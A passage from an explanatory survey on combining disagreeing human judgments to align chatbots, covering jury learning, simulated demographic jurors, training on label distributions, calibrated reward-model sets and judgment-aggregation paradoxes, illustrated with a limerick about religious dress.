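The paper leaves open who should be on the jury, but the choice of *w* can make it matter less who is on it. Suppose jurors score the three possible replies to the limerick by rank, and *w* is the score of the least satisfied juror. The caveated answer then wins on both the 4/3/3 and the 6/2/2 jury, because it is nobody's last choice.

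Another option is to let the opposing sides pick the jury. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026), which is about courts, describes a procedure in which both litigants rank the candidates while the jury stays proportional. If both sides prefer Alice to Bob, the procedure never seats Bob without also seating Alice. But a litigant can sometimes gain by ranking candidates dishonestly. In one example, the first litigant prefers candidates A, B and C in that order, and the second prefers B, A and C. If the second is honest, the first does better by ranking B last. Letting the opposing sides choose the jury instead of the developer would therefore introduce tactical voting.

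### What a demographic seat predicts

The limerick jury worked neatly because every believer wanted a refusal and nobody else did. Real demographic traits predict verdicts much less well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined three datasets in which many people had judged the same texts. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in verdicts on a text. Overall agreement was 63–71%, and two people from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

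Suppose that half of the believers and a third of everyone else would refuse the limerick, which still makes 40 people in 100. The table shows how often a random jury of ten would refuse it if refusal requires six votes and the jurors come from a large population with these proportions.

| Who would refuse | Four seats for believers | Six seats for believers |
|---|---|---|
| All believers, nobody else | 0% of juries | 100% of juries |
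| Half of believers, a third of others | 16% of juries | 22% of juries |

In the second row, the median jury allows the limerick under either seat allocation. Even with believers in all ten seats, only 38% of juries would refuse. A developer who reserved six seats for believers might think this protected a minority view when it hardly changed the result.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn how people's traits relate to their verdicts. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, on ratings by 2,614 annotators across five tasks. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for annotators in the training data, but giving it their ID number improved them much more. For new annotators, the traits gave almost no benefit.

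The team found the reason when they split the familiar annotators by whether anyone else in the data shared their combination of traits. The traits helped mainly with people whose combination was unique, because it identified them individually. A model that seems to predict how a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree would vote may only be reproducing the votes of one such woman.

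The findings conflict. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) also found that traits added nothing once a model had the annotator's ID, but in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) traits improved predictions and IDs made them worse. They note that Gordon's team did not test a model with IDs and no traits. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a person's views from their group's average. Jury learning mostly avoids it when predicting an individual juror, but a developer can still commit it when choosing who fills the jury seats.

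Wang and colleagues offer a partial defence of demographic information. They divide a person's verdict on a text into three parts:

$$\text{verdict} = \text{baseline for the text} + \text{shift for the person's traits} + \text{personal remainder}$$

If the remainders are independent with variance σ², averaging over *n* people reduces their variance to σ²/*n*, while the average shift stays the same. In a jury of twelve, that variance falls to a twelfth, so a small demographic shift is easier to detect. The experiments fit this account. Giving trained models a person's traits did not improve predictions for individuals. When the models also reasoned about how those traits might affect the person's reaction, their mean squared error in predicting the share of all annotators who found a text offensive fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

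Allocating jury seats by demographics may therefore shift the jury's average in a predictable direction, but usually not far. A shift that small would flip only close cases, which is consistent with the moderators' juries having the most effect on divisive comments.

Values may be a better basis than demographics for choosing jurors. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. These profiles predicted the person's other ratings better than demographics did in every dataset with demographic data except a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation was very informative. The person's past ratings were the best predictor. Grouping people by profile also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar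 size.

A developer could then reserve some seats for people who put free expression first and others for people who put respect for religion first. For the limerick, this might separate groups 1, 2 and 3 even if they had identical demographics. But the better a seat's description predicts the juror's verdict, the closer the developer comes to choosing the jury's verdict.

### Language models and simulated jurors

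Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, extends the jury from labelling comments to choosing a chatbot's replies. A language model writes several candidate replies, each juror's personal reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. In a small demonstration, each juror was represented by six weights on moral concerns such as care, equality and authority, estimated from the juror's choices between pairs of replies. The jurors were simulated, and Freedman set their values by hand to resemble people of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries.

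Each jury had 30 members, and Freedman drew every type of jury 200 times. On most questions, juries from different centuries elected different replies. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the winner in 7 of 9 contests. With jurors from all three centuries, the rules agreed in only 1 of 3. On a question about marriage, the most frequent winner under one rule won in only 41% of the mixed juries. Three questions can't establish a general pattern, but they suggest that the choice of rule and the random selection of jurors matter most for diverse juries, the kind that the moderators wanted. The rule also changes the result for the limerick. The 4/3/3 jury allows it by 6 to 4 in a yes-or-no vote, but refuses it if the reply with the most first choices wins.

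Freedman's jurors need some record of a person's choices. It takes less data to tell a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. Xu and colleagues tried this to fill gaps in their data and found that the model's ratings matched human ones moderately well.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives reason to be careful about prompting models to answer as members of a demographic group. It compared 23 language models with human annotators who had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Without a demographic prompt, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. Prompting chatbot-style models to answer as Black annotators moved their ratings further from Black annotators' actual ratings, most of all on offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052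 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, but prompting the models to answer as women raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

The fault seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, because the same prompts brought the raw models closer to every group. Larger models did not respond to the prompts any better. A developer who used such jurors to protect a minority could end up representing a stereotype of that minority.

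Simulated jurors may also agree too much. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gave several language models the personas of different experts and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Different personas on the same model scored about 0.68 to 0.90, while the same persona on different models scored 0.48 to 0.64. Twelve personas on one model may therefore provide closer to one independent verdict than twelve.

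A model predicts a real person's verdicts better from examples of their past verdicts than from a description of them. One of the two tasks in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a research competition on learning from disagreement, was to predict how a particular annotator would label an item. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that language models could do this effectively when given examples of the annotator's earlier labels.

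### Jurors who never hear the case

Annotators don't choose to cast the votes that the system predicts for them, even when the predictions are accurate. Each annotator rated about 20 comments, and the system can use their predicted views to decide any number of others. They can't decline to serve, ask what a comment meant or change their minds after hearing an argument. Gordon and colleagues leave deliberation out of the method. They also warn that an attacker might recover private facts about jurors, such as their sexual orientation, and suggest telling annotators about this risk in advance. They mention WeBuildAI, a project in which people design the models that vote for them, which comes closer to consent.

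The problem remains when jurors are real people who never talk to each other. For *Digital Jurors*, Yu (2025) interviewed 15 members of the public who act as jurors for the Chinese platforms Douyin and Weibo. They joined out of a sense of civic duty, but Yu concludes that the lack of steps such as deliberation limits the system's democratic legitimacy.

Predictions can also help decide when to ask people. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built *Venire*, a tool for Reddit moderators, who usually decide cases alone. It predicts how each member of the team would rule and, when they seem likely to disagree, recommends that a panel of them vote on the case.

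On the same 107,620 comments that Gordon's team used, the model predicted individual verdicts with 82% accuracy. Koshy and colleagues then simulated a system in which one person decides each comment and a panel reviews the decisions that differ most from the predicted majority view. Reviewing just over 30% of comments made decisions almost as consistent as reviewing all of them. In a second test, where 34 people applied a real Reddit rule against rudeness, the panel had to review about 60% of comments to get a similar result.

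Consistency here means agreeing with the majority of a comment's raters, so the panels mostly overrule people who hold a minority view. Koshy and colleagues also tried sending the most divisive comments to panels instead. This revealed more dissent than choosing comments randomly, but it hardly improved consistency. When a comment splits people 3–2, a second opinion is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority.

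## Distributional targets: training on the spread of verdicts

Majority vote and jury learning both end with a single verdict on each case, however evenly people are split. A developer can instead train a model on the *label distribution*, the shares of people who gave each verdict. The training label for the limerick is then "40% refuse, 60% allow", which researchers call a soft label. The model learns to predict how people would split over requests that nobody has judged, and the developer decides separately how the chatbot should respond when people disagree.

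### How a model learns the shares

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss for label distributions is cross-entropy. If $p_v$ is the share of people who gave verdict *v* and $q_v$ is the share that the model predicts, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_v p_v \ln q_v$$

For the limerick, the loss is −0.4 ln *q* − 0.6 ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the predicted share for "refuse". It is lowest at *q* = 0.4, where it equals 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at *q* = 0.01. If the developer had kept only the majority label, the loss would be −ln(1 − *q*), which keeps falling as *q* approaches zero, so training would push the model towards predicting that nobody chose "refuse".

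Shares from small panels are noisy. If 60% of a population would allow a request and 40% would refuse it, the "refuse" share from five annotators is off by 17 percentage points on average. But these errors go in both directions, so a model trained on thousands of similar requests can still learn the true 40%. Majority labels from the same panels would be "allow" 68% of the time, and no amount of extra data would correct that.

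A predicted share is different from a model's confidence in its answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a label that 60% of annotators chose. A model that is 100% confident in that label is right about the majority, but its confidence doesn't show that 40% of annotators chose differently.

### From a predicted split to a reply

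Even a perfect prediction of 40/60 doesn't settle whether to write the limerick. The table compares three rules for acting on it.

| Rule | Chance of refusal | Chance that two identical requests get different replies | Agreement with a random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the largest share | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Refuse if more than a third object | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Sample in proportion to the shares | 40% | 48% | 52% |

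Following the largest predicted share is majority vote with a predicted majority. A threshold lets a large enough minority prevail. Suppose the developer thinks that writing the limerick against someone's wishes is twice as bad as refusing against someone's wishes. If 40% object and 60% would allow it, the weighted harm is 40 × 2 = 80 for allowing and 60 for refusing, so the chatbot should refuse. In general, if wrongly allowing is *c* times as bad as wrongly refusing, the chatbot should refuse whenever the share who object is above 1/(1 + *c*), which is a third when *c* = 2.

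A threshold treats identical requests the same way, but two requests with predicted shares of 32% and 34% would fall on opposite sides of it. A view held by fewer than a third of people never prevails. The developer has to choose *c* because the verdicts contain no information about it.

Sampling gives each view a proportional share of the outcomes. The 40 people who want a refusal get one 40% of the time instead of never, and the 60 who want the limerick get it 60% of the time instead of always. But the chatbot fails even the weak form of consistency, and users can exploit this. Someone who asks three times has a 94% chance of getting the limerick at least once, so the refusals may prevent very few limericks.

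*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* accepts that randomness is unsuitable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, such as in customer support. Another risk it raises is that a model that repeats opinions in proportion will also repeat harmful ones, unless the developer limits it to reasonable answers. (Maximal lotteries, a more selective kind of random choice, belong with the voting rules discussed later.)

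### Several views in one reply

*A Roadmap* uses the term *distributional pluralism* for a model that gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers can add their own restrictions, for example for safety.

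*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) proposes two measures of Overton pluralism. *Coverage* is the fraction of people's views that the model includes, and *validity* is the fraction of the model's views that people actually hold. A chatbot that lists every conceivable opinion gets full coverage but low validity. Neither measure depends on how many people hold each view, so a reply could give a fringe opinion as much space as a common one and still score perfectly. *A Roadmap* suggests reducing this false balance by stating how much support each view has.

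This works well when a user asks whether it is wrong to mock religious dress. It works less well for the limerick, because the chatbot can't both write it and refuse. It could explain the objection and then write the limerick, which is close to the caveated answer, but the 40 people who want a refusal still wouldn't get one.

Ordinary chatbot training may already encourage some Overton pluralism, because longer answers typically include a few perspectives, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model directly for Overton pluralism. Little evidence shows whose views such replies cover. Of the 29 studies that Wu and Bodhwani could classify by aim and population, four concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those four tested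 coverage separately by country or subgroup.

### A small set of reward models

Each label distribution describes a single case, so it doesn't show whether the people who would refuse the limerick would also refuse a joke about prayer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with several reward models, each of which applies one way of judging replies to every case. The developer can then use each one to train a separate version of the chatbot.

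A set of reward models is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two replies, the share of the set that prefers the first equals the share of people who do. Suppose that the reward models $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ have weights $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1. For a request *x* and replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, the set's share is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[r_j(x, y_1) > r_j(x, y_2)]$$

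where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The calibration error is the average of $(\hat{p} - p^*)^2$ over requests and pairs of replies, where $p^*$ is the true share of people.

In the limerick case, a developer could get perfect calibration with three reward models that rank the replies as groups 1, 2 and 3 do, weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Larger populations don't require many more models. If a developer could copy the preferences of *k* random people, the expected error would be at most 1/(4*k*), whatever the size of the population. With ten people, the error would be at most 0.025, which corresponds to a typical miss of 16 percentage points.

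Developers can't observe anyone's complete preferences, so Halpern and colleagues build the set from vote shares:

1. Train one reward model to match the shares as closely as it can.
2. For each pair of replies, subtract the set's share from the true share.
3. Train another reward model to predict these remaining errors, and add it to the set.
4. Readjust all the weights to reduce the total error, then repeat from step 2.

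The procedure never uses annotators' identities or group labels, unlike methods that fit a model to each named community.

Halpern and colleagues fitted eight reward models, built on Llama 3 8B, to each of four datasets. Three contain human verdicts: MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a collection of Reddit summaries. The fourth, PersonalLLM, uses verdicts from ten existing reward models instead. The majority's average share of the verdicts ranged from 63% in MultiPref to 84% for the Reddit summaries. On requests held back from training, sets of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than the best possible single model that always picks one winner. The gains tapered off at about six models.

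That comparison is fairly easy to win. On a 60–40 pair, a model that always picks the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16, while a single model that predicts a 60% share has none. The case for using several reward models therefore depends on whether they represent different points of view. The team had them rank 100 replies to each of 50 prompts and found that their rankings differed, though least for the Reddit summaries.

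The published examples differ more in style than in values. For a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, five reward models all selected cautious, neutral replies that varied in tone, focus and detail. This may be due to the data, because annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 disagreed about length far more often than about whether to refuse.

Even perfect pairwise calibration can lose a minority view. The two columns below give the same result for every pair of replies to the limerick request.

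| Ranking, best first | The 100 people | Another calibrated set |
|---|---|---|
| refuse, caveated, full | 40% | 10% |
| full, caveated, refuse | 30% | 0% |
| caveated, full, refuse | 30% | 60% |
| refuse, full, caveated | 0% | 30% |

In both columns, 40% prefer refusal to either answer, and 70% prefer the caveated answer to the full one. Yet 30 of the 100 people rank the full answer first, while none of the reward models do. A chatbot that drew on those models might never give it. The set of models also includes a 30% group that nobody belongs to, so a developer shouldn't assume that each reward model stands for a real group, as Wu and Bodhwani also warn. To tell the two columns apart, a developer would have to ask people for their favourites, as in the first section's example of scattered views and opposed camps.

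Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove outlier reward models, those that disagree with the population unusually often, without losing much calibration. This could keep out extreme views, but it could also remove a legitimate minority view. On very divided data, it removes no models. The cutoff is more than twice the lowest disagreement rate any reward model could achieve, so for MultiPref it is above 74%. Even a model that always matched the minority's preference would disagree with a random MultiPref annotator only 63% of the time.

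### One draw per user

Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the resulting chatbots: combine or display all their replies, let users pick one, or draw one at random for each request. Drawing a new chatbot for each request is as inconsistent as sampling verdicts. Suppose that chatbots with 40% of the weight refuse all jokes about religious dress and the rest allow them. A user who asks for a limerick about nuns' habits and then one about monks' robes would get one and be refused the other 48% of the time.

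A developer could instead draw one chatbot for each user and keep that assignment. Both requests would then go to the same chatbot, which would treat them alike if its own judgments are consistent. Asking again wouldn't get the user a different verdict unless they opened a new account. Drawing once per conversation gives weaker protection, since anyone can start a new conversation.

If two people ask for the limerick, there is still a 48% chance that one gets it and the other doesn't. Each user's treatment could follow a single rule, but that rule would be chosen at random. A new draw for each request would give everyone a mix of good and bad luck, whereas a permanent draw leaves some users with a chatbot they always disagree with.

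### How well models predict the spread

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* describes the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets. In the largest dataset, about five people judged whether each social media reply was ironic. The best system's prediction of the share who judged a reply ironic was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that made the same prediction for every reply. Some of the 21 points comes from the noise in five-person panels, so the system's predictions were probably closer than that to the true shares. On sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6, the best system's error was 0.75 points, compared with 1.17 for the baseline.

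The three top-ranked systems all predicted each annotator's verdict and then added the verdicts up, much as jury learning does. This approach isn't always necessary, because a system with no information about annotators tied for first place on irony. The competition didn't test predictions for new annotators.

A small average error can hide the loss of a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people split 70/20/10 over three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0. The model misplaces only 10% of the responses, but it leaves out an answer that one person in ten gave. Errors for different groups can also cancel out. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour an option, a model that swaps the two groups' figures still predicts the overall 50% correctly.

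General-purpose language models can predict shares without any training on the verdicts. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 of them on 20 datasets of human answers, using a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than giving every option an equal share. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, so stronger models released since may well score higher. On questions that different groups answer differently, predictions were worse for specific groups than for the whole population. The drop was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious people are, so models may be poor at predicting what believers think of the limerick.

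Ni and colleagues tested language models on cases where annotators were sharply divided over hate speech, emotions or which of two chatbot replies was better. On each of the five datasets, the best language model's prediction of how annotators split was off by 16 to 18 percentage points. At least a third of annotators were in the minority in every case, so anyone who knew that and always guessed 50% would have been off by at most 17 points. Small models trained on thousands of human verdicts beat the best language model on every dataset except the one on hate speech.

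Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, had more trouble with these cases, beating otherwise similar models in only 18% of comparisons. In the sample of reasoning that Ni's team read, these models usually assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. More recently, *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Kulmizev and colleagues that language models' label distributions only partly match human disagreement.

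### Whether preference training narrows the spread

Standard training on human preferences seems to make a model's answers less varied than people's. In 2024, *A Roadmap* compared models' answers before and after this training with people's answers to surveys from three countries and to a personality test. Training moved the models further from the human distribution in almost every comparison. For Gemma 7B and American survey answers, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match.

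We would expect this from the reward formula in the first section, because with β = 3, a 60–40 preference becomes a 77–23 split.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 models with versions given further training to follow instructions, and found that the training's effect on predictions depends on how much people disagree. It improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a 76–24 split on a yes-or-no question, and on the most divided questions training made predictions worse. A 60–40 split like the limerick's is well inside the range where training does harm. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the team read the original models' probabilities directly but asked the trained ones to state percentages.

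A chatbot's stated percentages may also differ from its behaviour. It could correctly report that 40% of people would refuse the limerick and still write it every time. On divided cases, Ni and colleagues found that in 98% of comparisons, the percentages language models stated were more accurate than the frequencies in ten sampled answers. This was partly because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, which favours the majority. A developer who wants proportional replies would therefore do better to ask the model for the percentages and make the random draw separately.

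### When dissent is a mistake

A model trained on the spread of verdicts also learns from people's mistakes. Suppose everyone agrees that a chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb, but 2% of verdicts are "allow" because annotators clicked the wrong button. A chatbot that samples its decisions in proportion to the verdicts would help with one such request in 50. It would always refuse if it followed the majority, or if it refused whenever more than a third of people objected. The problem therefore comes mainly from sampling from the shares rather than predicting them.

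Ni and colleagues cite several studies that found most disagreement has systematic causes, such as ambiguity, rather than carelessness. Their own results partly test this, because a model can't predict where random slips will occur in new cases. On hate speech, a small trained model's predictions of disagreement had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual disagreement. For preferences between chatbot replies, the correlation was only 0.02 for the same kind of model and 0.23 for the best language model. These results support treating disagreement over hate speech as systematic, but only weakly support doing the same for chatbot preferences.

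Developers can also try to remove mistakes before training, for example with Gordon's correction for slips. In VariErr, one of the datasets used in the 2025 competition, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels, then judged whether each label and explanation was valid. This check is likely to remove misclicks and can still keep unusual readings that have good reasons behind them. For moral disagreements, though, it works only if annotators are willing to accept reasons they don't share.

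Ni's team used a simpler filter, counting a case as divided only if at least two annotators dissented. If each of five annotators makes a mistake on 5% of cases, two or more make one on the same case only 2% of the time. But the filter also hides small minorities. A view held by one person in ten appears on 41% of panels of five, but it has two or more supporters on only 8%.

Developers may not want to reproduce all sincere dissent either. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population's views. The window of reasonable answers in *A Roadmap* would exclude some harmful views, but it could also exclude harmless ones, because a view with few supporters can qualify only if there is evidence for it. It is hard to say what would count as evidence that a limerick is offensive.

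## Courts and precedents: keeping verdicts consistent across cases

Majority votes, juries and label distributions all deal with one request at a time, so they don't ensure that decisions on different requests are consistent. Courts with several judges have the same problem. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager illustrated it in 1986 with a three-judge court, and *Judgment aggregation* (List, 2012) uses their example to introduce the theory of how groups combine judgments on connected questions.

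The court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid the action? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

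Even when every judge applies the law correctly, a majority can find that each condition for liability holds while a majority also finds that the defendant isn't liable. In that case, the defendant wins if the judges vote on liability itself (*conclusion-based voting*) but loses if they vote on each condition and apply the law to the results (*premise-based voting*).

Kornhauser named this the *doctrinal paradox*. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise whenever a group takes positions on connected questions, even without a legal doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar observations to Poisson in 1837.

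The 100 people split over the limerick in the same way. Premise-based voting leads to a refusal because 70 people accept each condition, but a conclusion-based vote is 60 to 40 for allowing it.

### The same conflict between cases

A developer who collects only verdicts never sees the votes on conditions, but the conflict can still appear between cases. Suppose one user asks for a cruel limerick about the same clothes. Everyone agrees that it is meant to demean, so the verdict depends on whether mocking the clothes targets the group. Another user asks for a limerick about the believers themselves, in the original's teasing tone. Everyone agrees that it targets the group, so the verdict depends on whether the tone is demeaning.

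| Request | Group 1 (40) | Group 2 (30) | Group 3 (30) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel joke about the clothes | refuse | refuse | allow | refuse, 70–30 |
| Teasing joke about the believers | refuse | allow | refuse | refuse, 70–30 |
| Original limerick | refuse | allow | allow | allow, 60–40 |

Refusing the cruel joke implies that mocking the clothes targets the group. Refusing the joke about believers implies that the teasing tone is demeaning. The original limerick mocks the clothes in that tone, so the rule that all 100 people accept requires refusing it, but the majority allows it. The majority's verdicts therefore violate the strong form of consistency, even though each voter's own verdicts satisfy it.

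The label distributions for these requests are 70%, 70% and 40% "refuse", and they don't contradict one another. List points out that averaging people's probabilities always preserves consistency, and a share of yes-or-no verdicts is such an average. The contradiction appears only when the chatbot has to turn each share into a decision, so a developer who trains on the spread of verdicts has only postponed the problem.

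### The List–Pettit theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the fault isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies when a group judges at least two separate propositions and a compound of them, such as "p and q". No aggregation rule can then meet all four of these requirements:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual judgments, as long as each person is consistent and takes a position on every proposition.
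- *Collective rationality*: the group is also consistent and takes a position on every proposition.
- *Systematicity*: the group's position on a proposition depends only on what people think of that proposition, and the same test applies to every proposition.
- *Anonymity*: everyone counts equally, so the result stays the same if two people swap their judgments.

The three judges' verdicts show why the requirements clash. Two judges accept that the contract forbade the action, two accept that the defendant did it, and two accept that the defendant isn't liable. Universal domain requires the rule to handle this combination. Systematicity and anonymity together mean that only the number of supporters matters. Each statement has two supporters, so the group must accept all three statements or reject all three.

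Collective rationality rules out accepting all three of these claims: the contract forbade the action, the defendant did it, and the defendant is not liable. Together they contradict the law. It also rules out rejecting all three, which would mean holding the defendant liable for something the contract didn't forbid and the defendant didn't do.

The argument also works for larger groups. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 40 accept both conditions, 20 accept only the first, 20 accept only the second, and 20 accept neither. Each condition then has 60 supporters, but 60 people also think the defendant isn't liable.

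Giving some people more weight than others doesn't help much. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed that if the group drops anonymity and keeps the other requirements, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which one person's judgments always become the group's.

Asking for numbers instead of yes or no doesn't help either. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Dietrich and List prove a similar impossibility theorem for such cases, with slightly different requirements. A developer who collects ratings from 1 to 5 for "targets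 a group", "demeaning" and "should refuse" could have the same problem.

### How often the clash arises

The theorem shows that some combinations of judgments cause a contradiction, but it doesn't show that they are common. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) examines how the chance of a paradox changes as a group grows. Under mild assumptions, the chance is always zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or does not approach zero.

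Which of these happens depends on how views are distributed. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, 64% of people accept both conditions, and the rest divide equally between accepting only the first, only the second and neither. Majorities then accept each condition and the conclusion, so large groups almost never contradict themselves. In another example, all four positions are equally common. Each condition then has about an even chance of getting a majority, while about three quarters of people reject the conclusion. The paradox occurs when both conditions get majorities, which happens about a quarter of the time however large the group is.

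The limerick is a harder case. The figures below are for panels drawn at random from a large population with the same 40/30/30 split as the 100 people.

| Panel size | Panels that accept both conditions but vote to allow |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 25 | 81% |
| 101 | 98% |

Larger panels made majority labels more stable, but they make this contradiction more likely because it reflects the population's actual views. It arises whenever more than half the people accept each condition but fewer than half accept both. It can't arise if average support for the two conditions is above 75%, because more than half the people must then accept both.

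The inconsistency also can't arise if people meet List's condition, which is that they can stand in a row so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority's judgments then match those of the person in the middle, who is consistent. This condition might hold if people differed only in how strict they were about jokes. It fails for the limerick because groups 2 and 3 want to allow the limerick for opposite reasons.

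Dietrich and List also find that, under assumptions like those of Condorcet's jury theorem, a group's judgments on every question converge on the truth as the group grows, and so become consistent with one another. They call these assumptions very unrealistic.

Evidence from real votes is scarce because, as Liu and Xia explain, the classic examples come from settings such as courts, where decisions are infrequent and private. A developer could measure the problem by asking annotators about the conditions as well as the verdict. Their answers would also show whether they accept the rule.

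### Voting on the conditions

Premise-based voting avoids contradictions because the group never votes on the verdict. The developer can also reuse the group's findings. Once people decide that mocking religious dress targets the religious group, that finding applies to every later joke about religious dress. A user who gets a refusal can also see the reason for it.

The drawback in the limerick case is that premise-based voting overrules 60 people who want the chatbot to write the limerick, though they all took part in the vote. Whenever premise-based voting and a direct vote on the verdict give different results, the smaller camp's verdict wins under premise-based voting. That camp could equally be people who want to mock someone, so the method is not a protection for vulnerable minorities. Which side benefits depends on how the rule divides the question into conditions.

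People can also manipulate the vote. Members of group 2 think the limerick targets the religious group but want the chatbot to write it. If 21 of them pretend that it doesn't target the group, that condition gets only 49 votes and the chatbot writes the limerick. List describes the same tactic in the court example, where judge 3 could save the defendant by denying that the defendant did the action. Dietrich and List prove that under any consistent rule that treats people and positions equally, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. Annotators who know nothing about the other votes would find it hard to exploit this.

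A more basic difficulty is that everyone has to agree on the rule. The example assumes that the 100 people do. If some of them thought jokes about clothes were always acceptable, even when they demeaned a religious group, their answers about the two conditions would no longer show what they wanted the chatbot to do.

A developer who doesn't want to override the 60 could demand a larger majority. List notes that with two conditions and one conclusion, a group that accepts only statements with more than two thirds support can't contradict itself. A consistent person accepts at most two of the three statements in a contradictory set, so support for the three adds up to at most 200%, and they can't all be above 66.7%. For the limerick, the group would accept both conditions, which have 70% support each, but neither "refuse" nor "allow" would reach two thirds. The group stays consistent by not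 reaching a verdict. A committee can leave the question open, but the chatbot still has to reply, so it follows the developer's default.

### Searching for the most coherent set of verdicts

Another repair is to consider all the verdicts together and pick the consistent set that overrules as few of them as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these *distance-based* rules come from computer science, where programs have to merge conflicting databases. For the three jokes, the agreed rule leaves four consistent policies.

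| Cruel joke about clothes | Teasing joke about believers | Original limerick | Verdicts overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | refuse | refuse | 30 + 30 + 60 = 120 |
| refuse | allow | allow | 30 + 70 + 40 = 140 |
| allow | refuse | allow | 70 + 30 + 40 = 140 |
| allow | allow | allow | 70 + 70 + 40 = 180 |

Refusing all three jokes overrules the fewest verdicts. But suppose the developer's collection also contains two near-copies of the original limerick, with the same 60–40 split. Refusing everything now overrules 240 verdicts, while allowing the limericks and one of the other jokes overrules only 220, so the search allows the limericks. The policy changes only because the developer happened to collect more limericks, even though nobody has changed their mind.

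Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, applied a related idea to real disagreements in May 2026. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters blame the poster, the other party, both or nobody. After 18 hours, a bot adopts the verdict of the comment with the most upvotes. The new system works from the reasons in the comments instead:

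1. A language model, GPT-5.1, reads each comment and records whether it treats the poster as having caused harm, intended it, shown empathy and apologised.
2. The model grades the comment's reasoning from 1 to 5 on justification, deliberation, ethical principle, fairness and freedom from bias.
3. The system turns these grades into weights. For harm and intent, the weight is (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias. For empathy and apology, it is (ethical principle + fairness) × freedom from bias.
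4. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, picks the answers to the four questions that overrule the least total weight.
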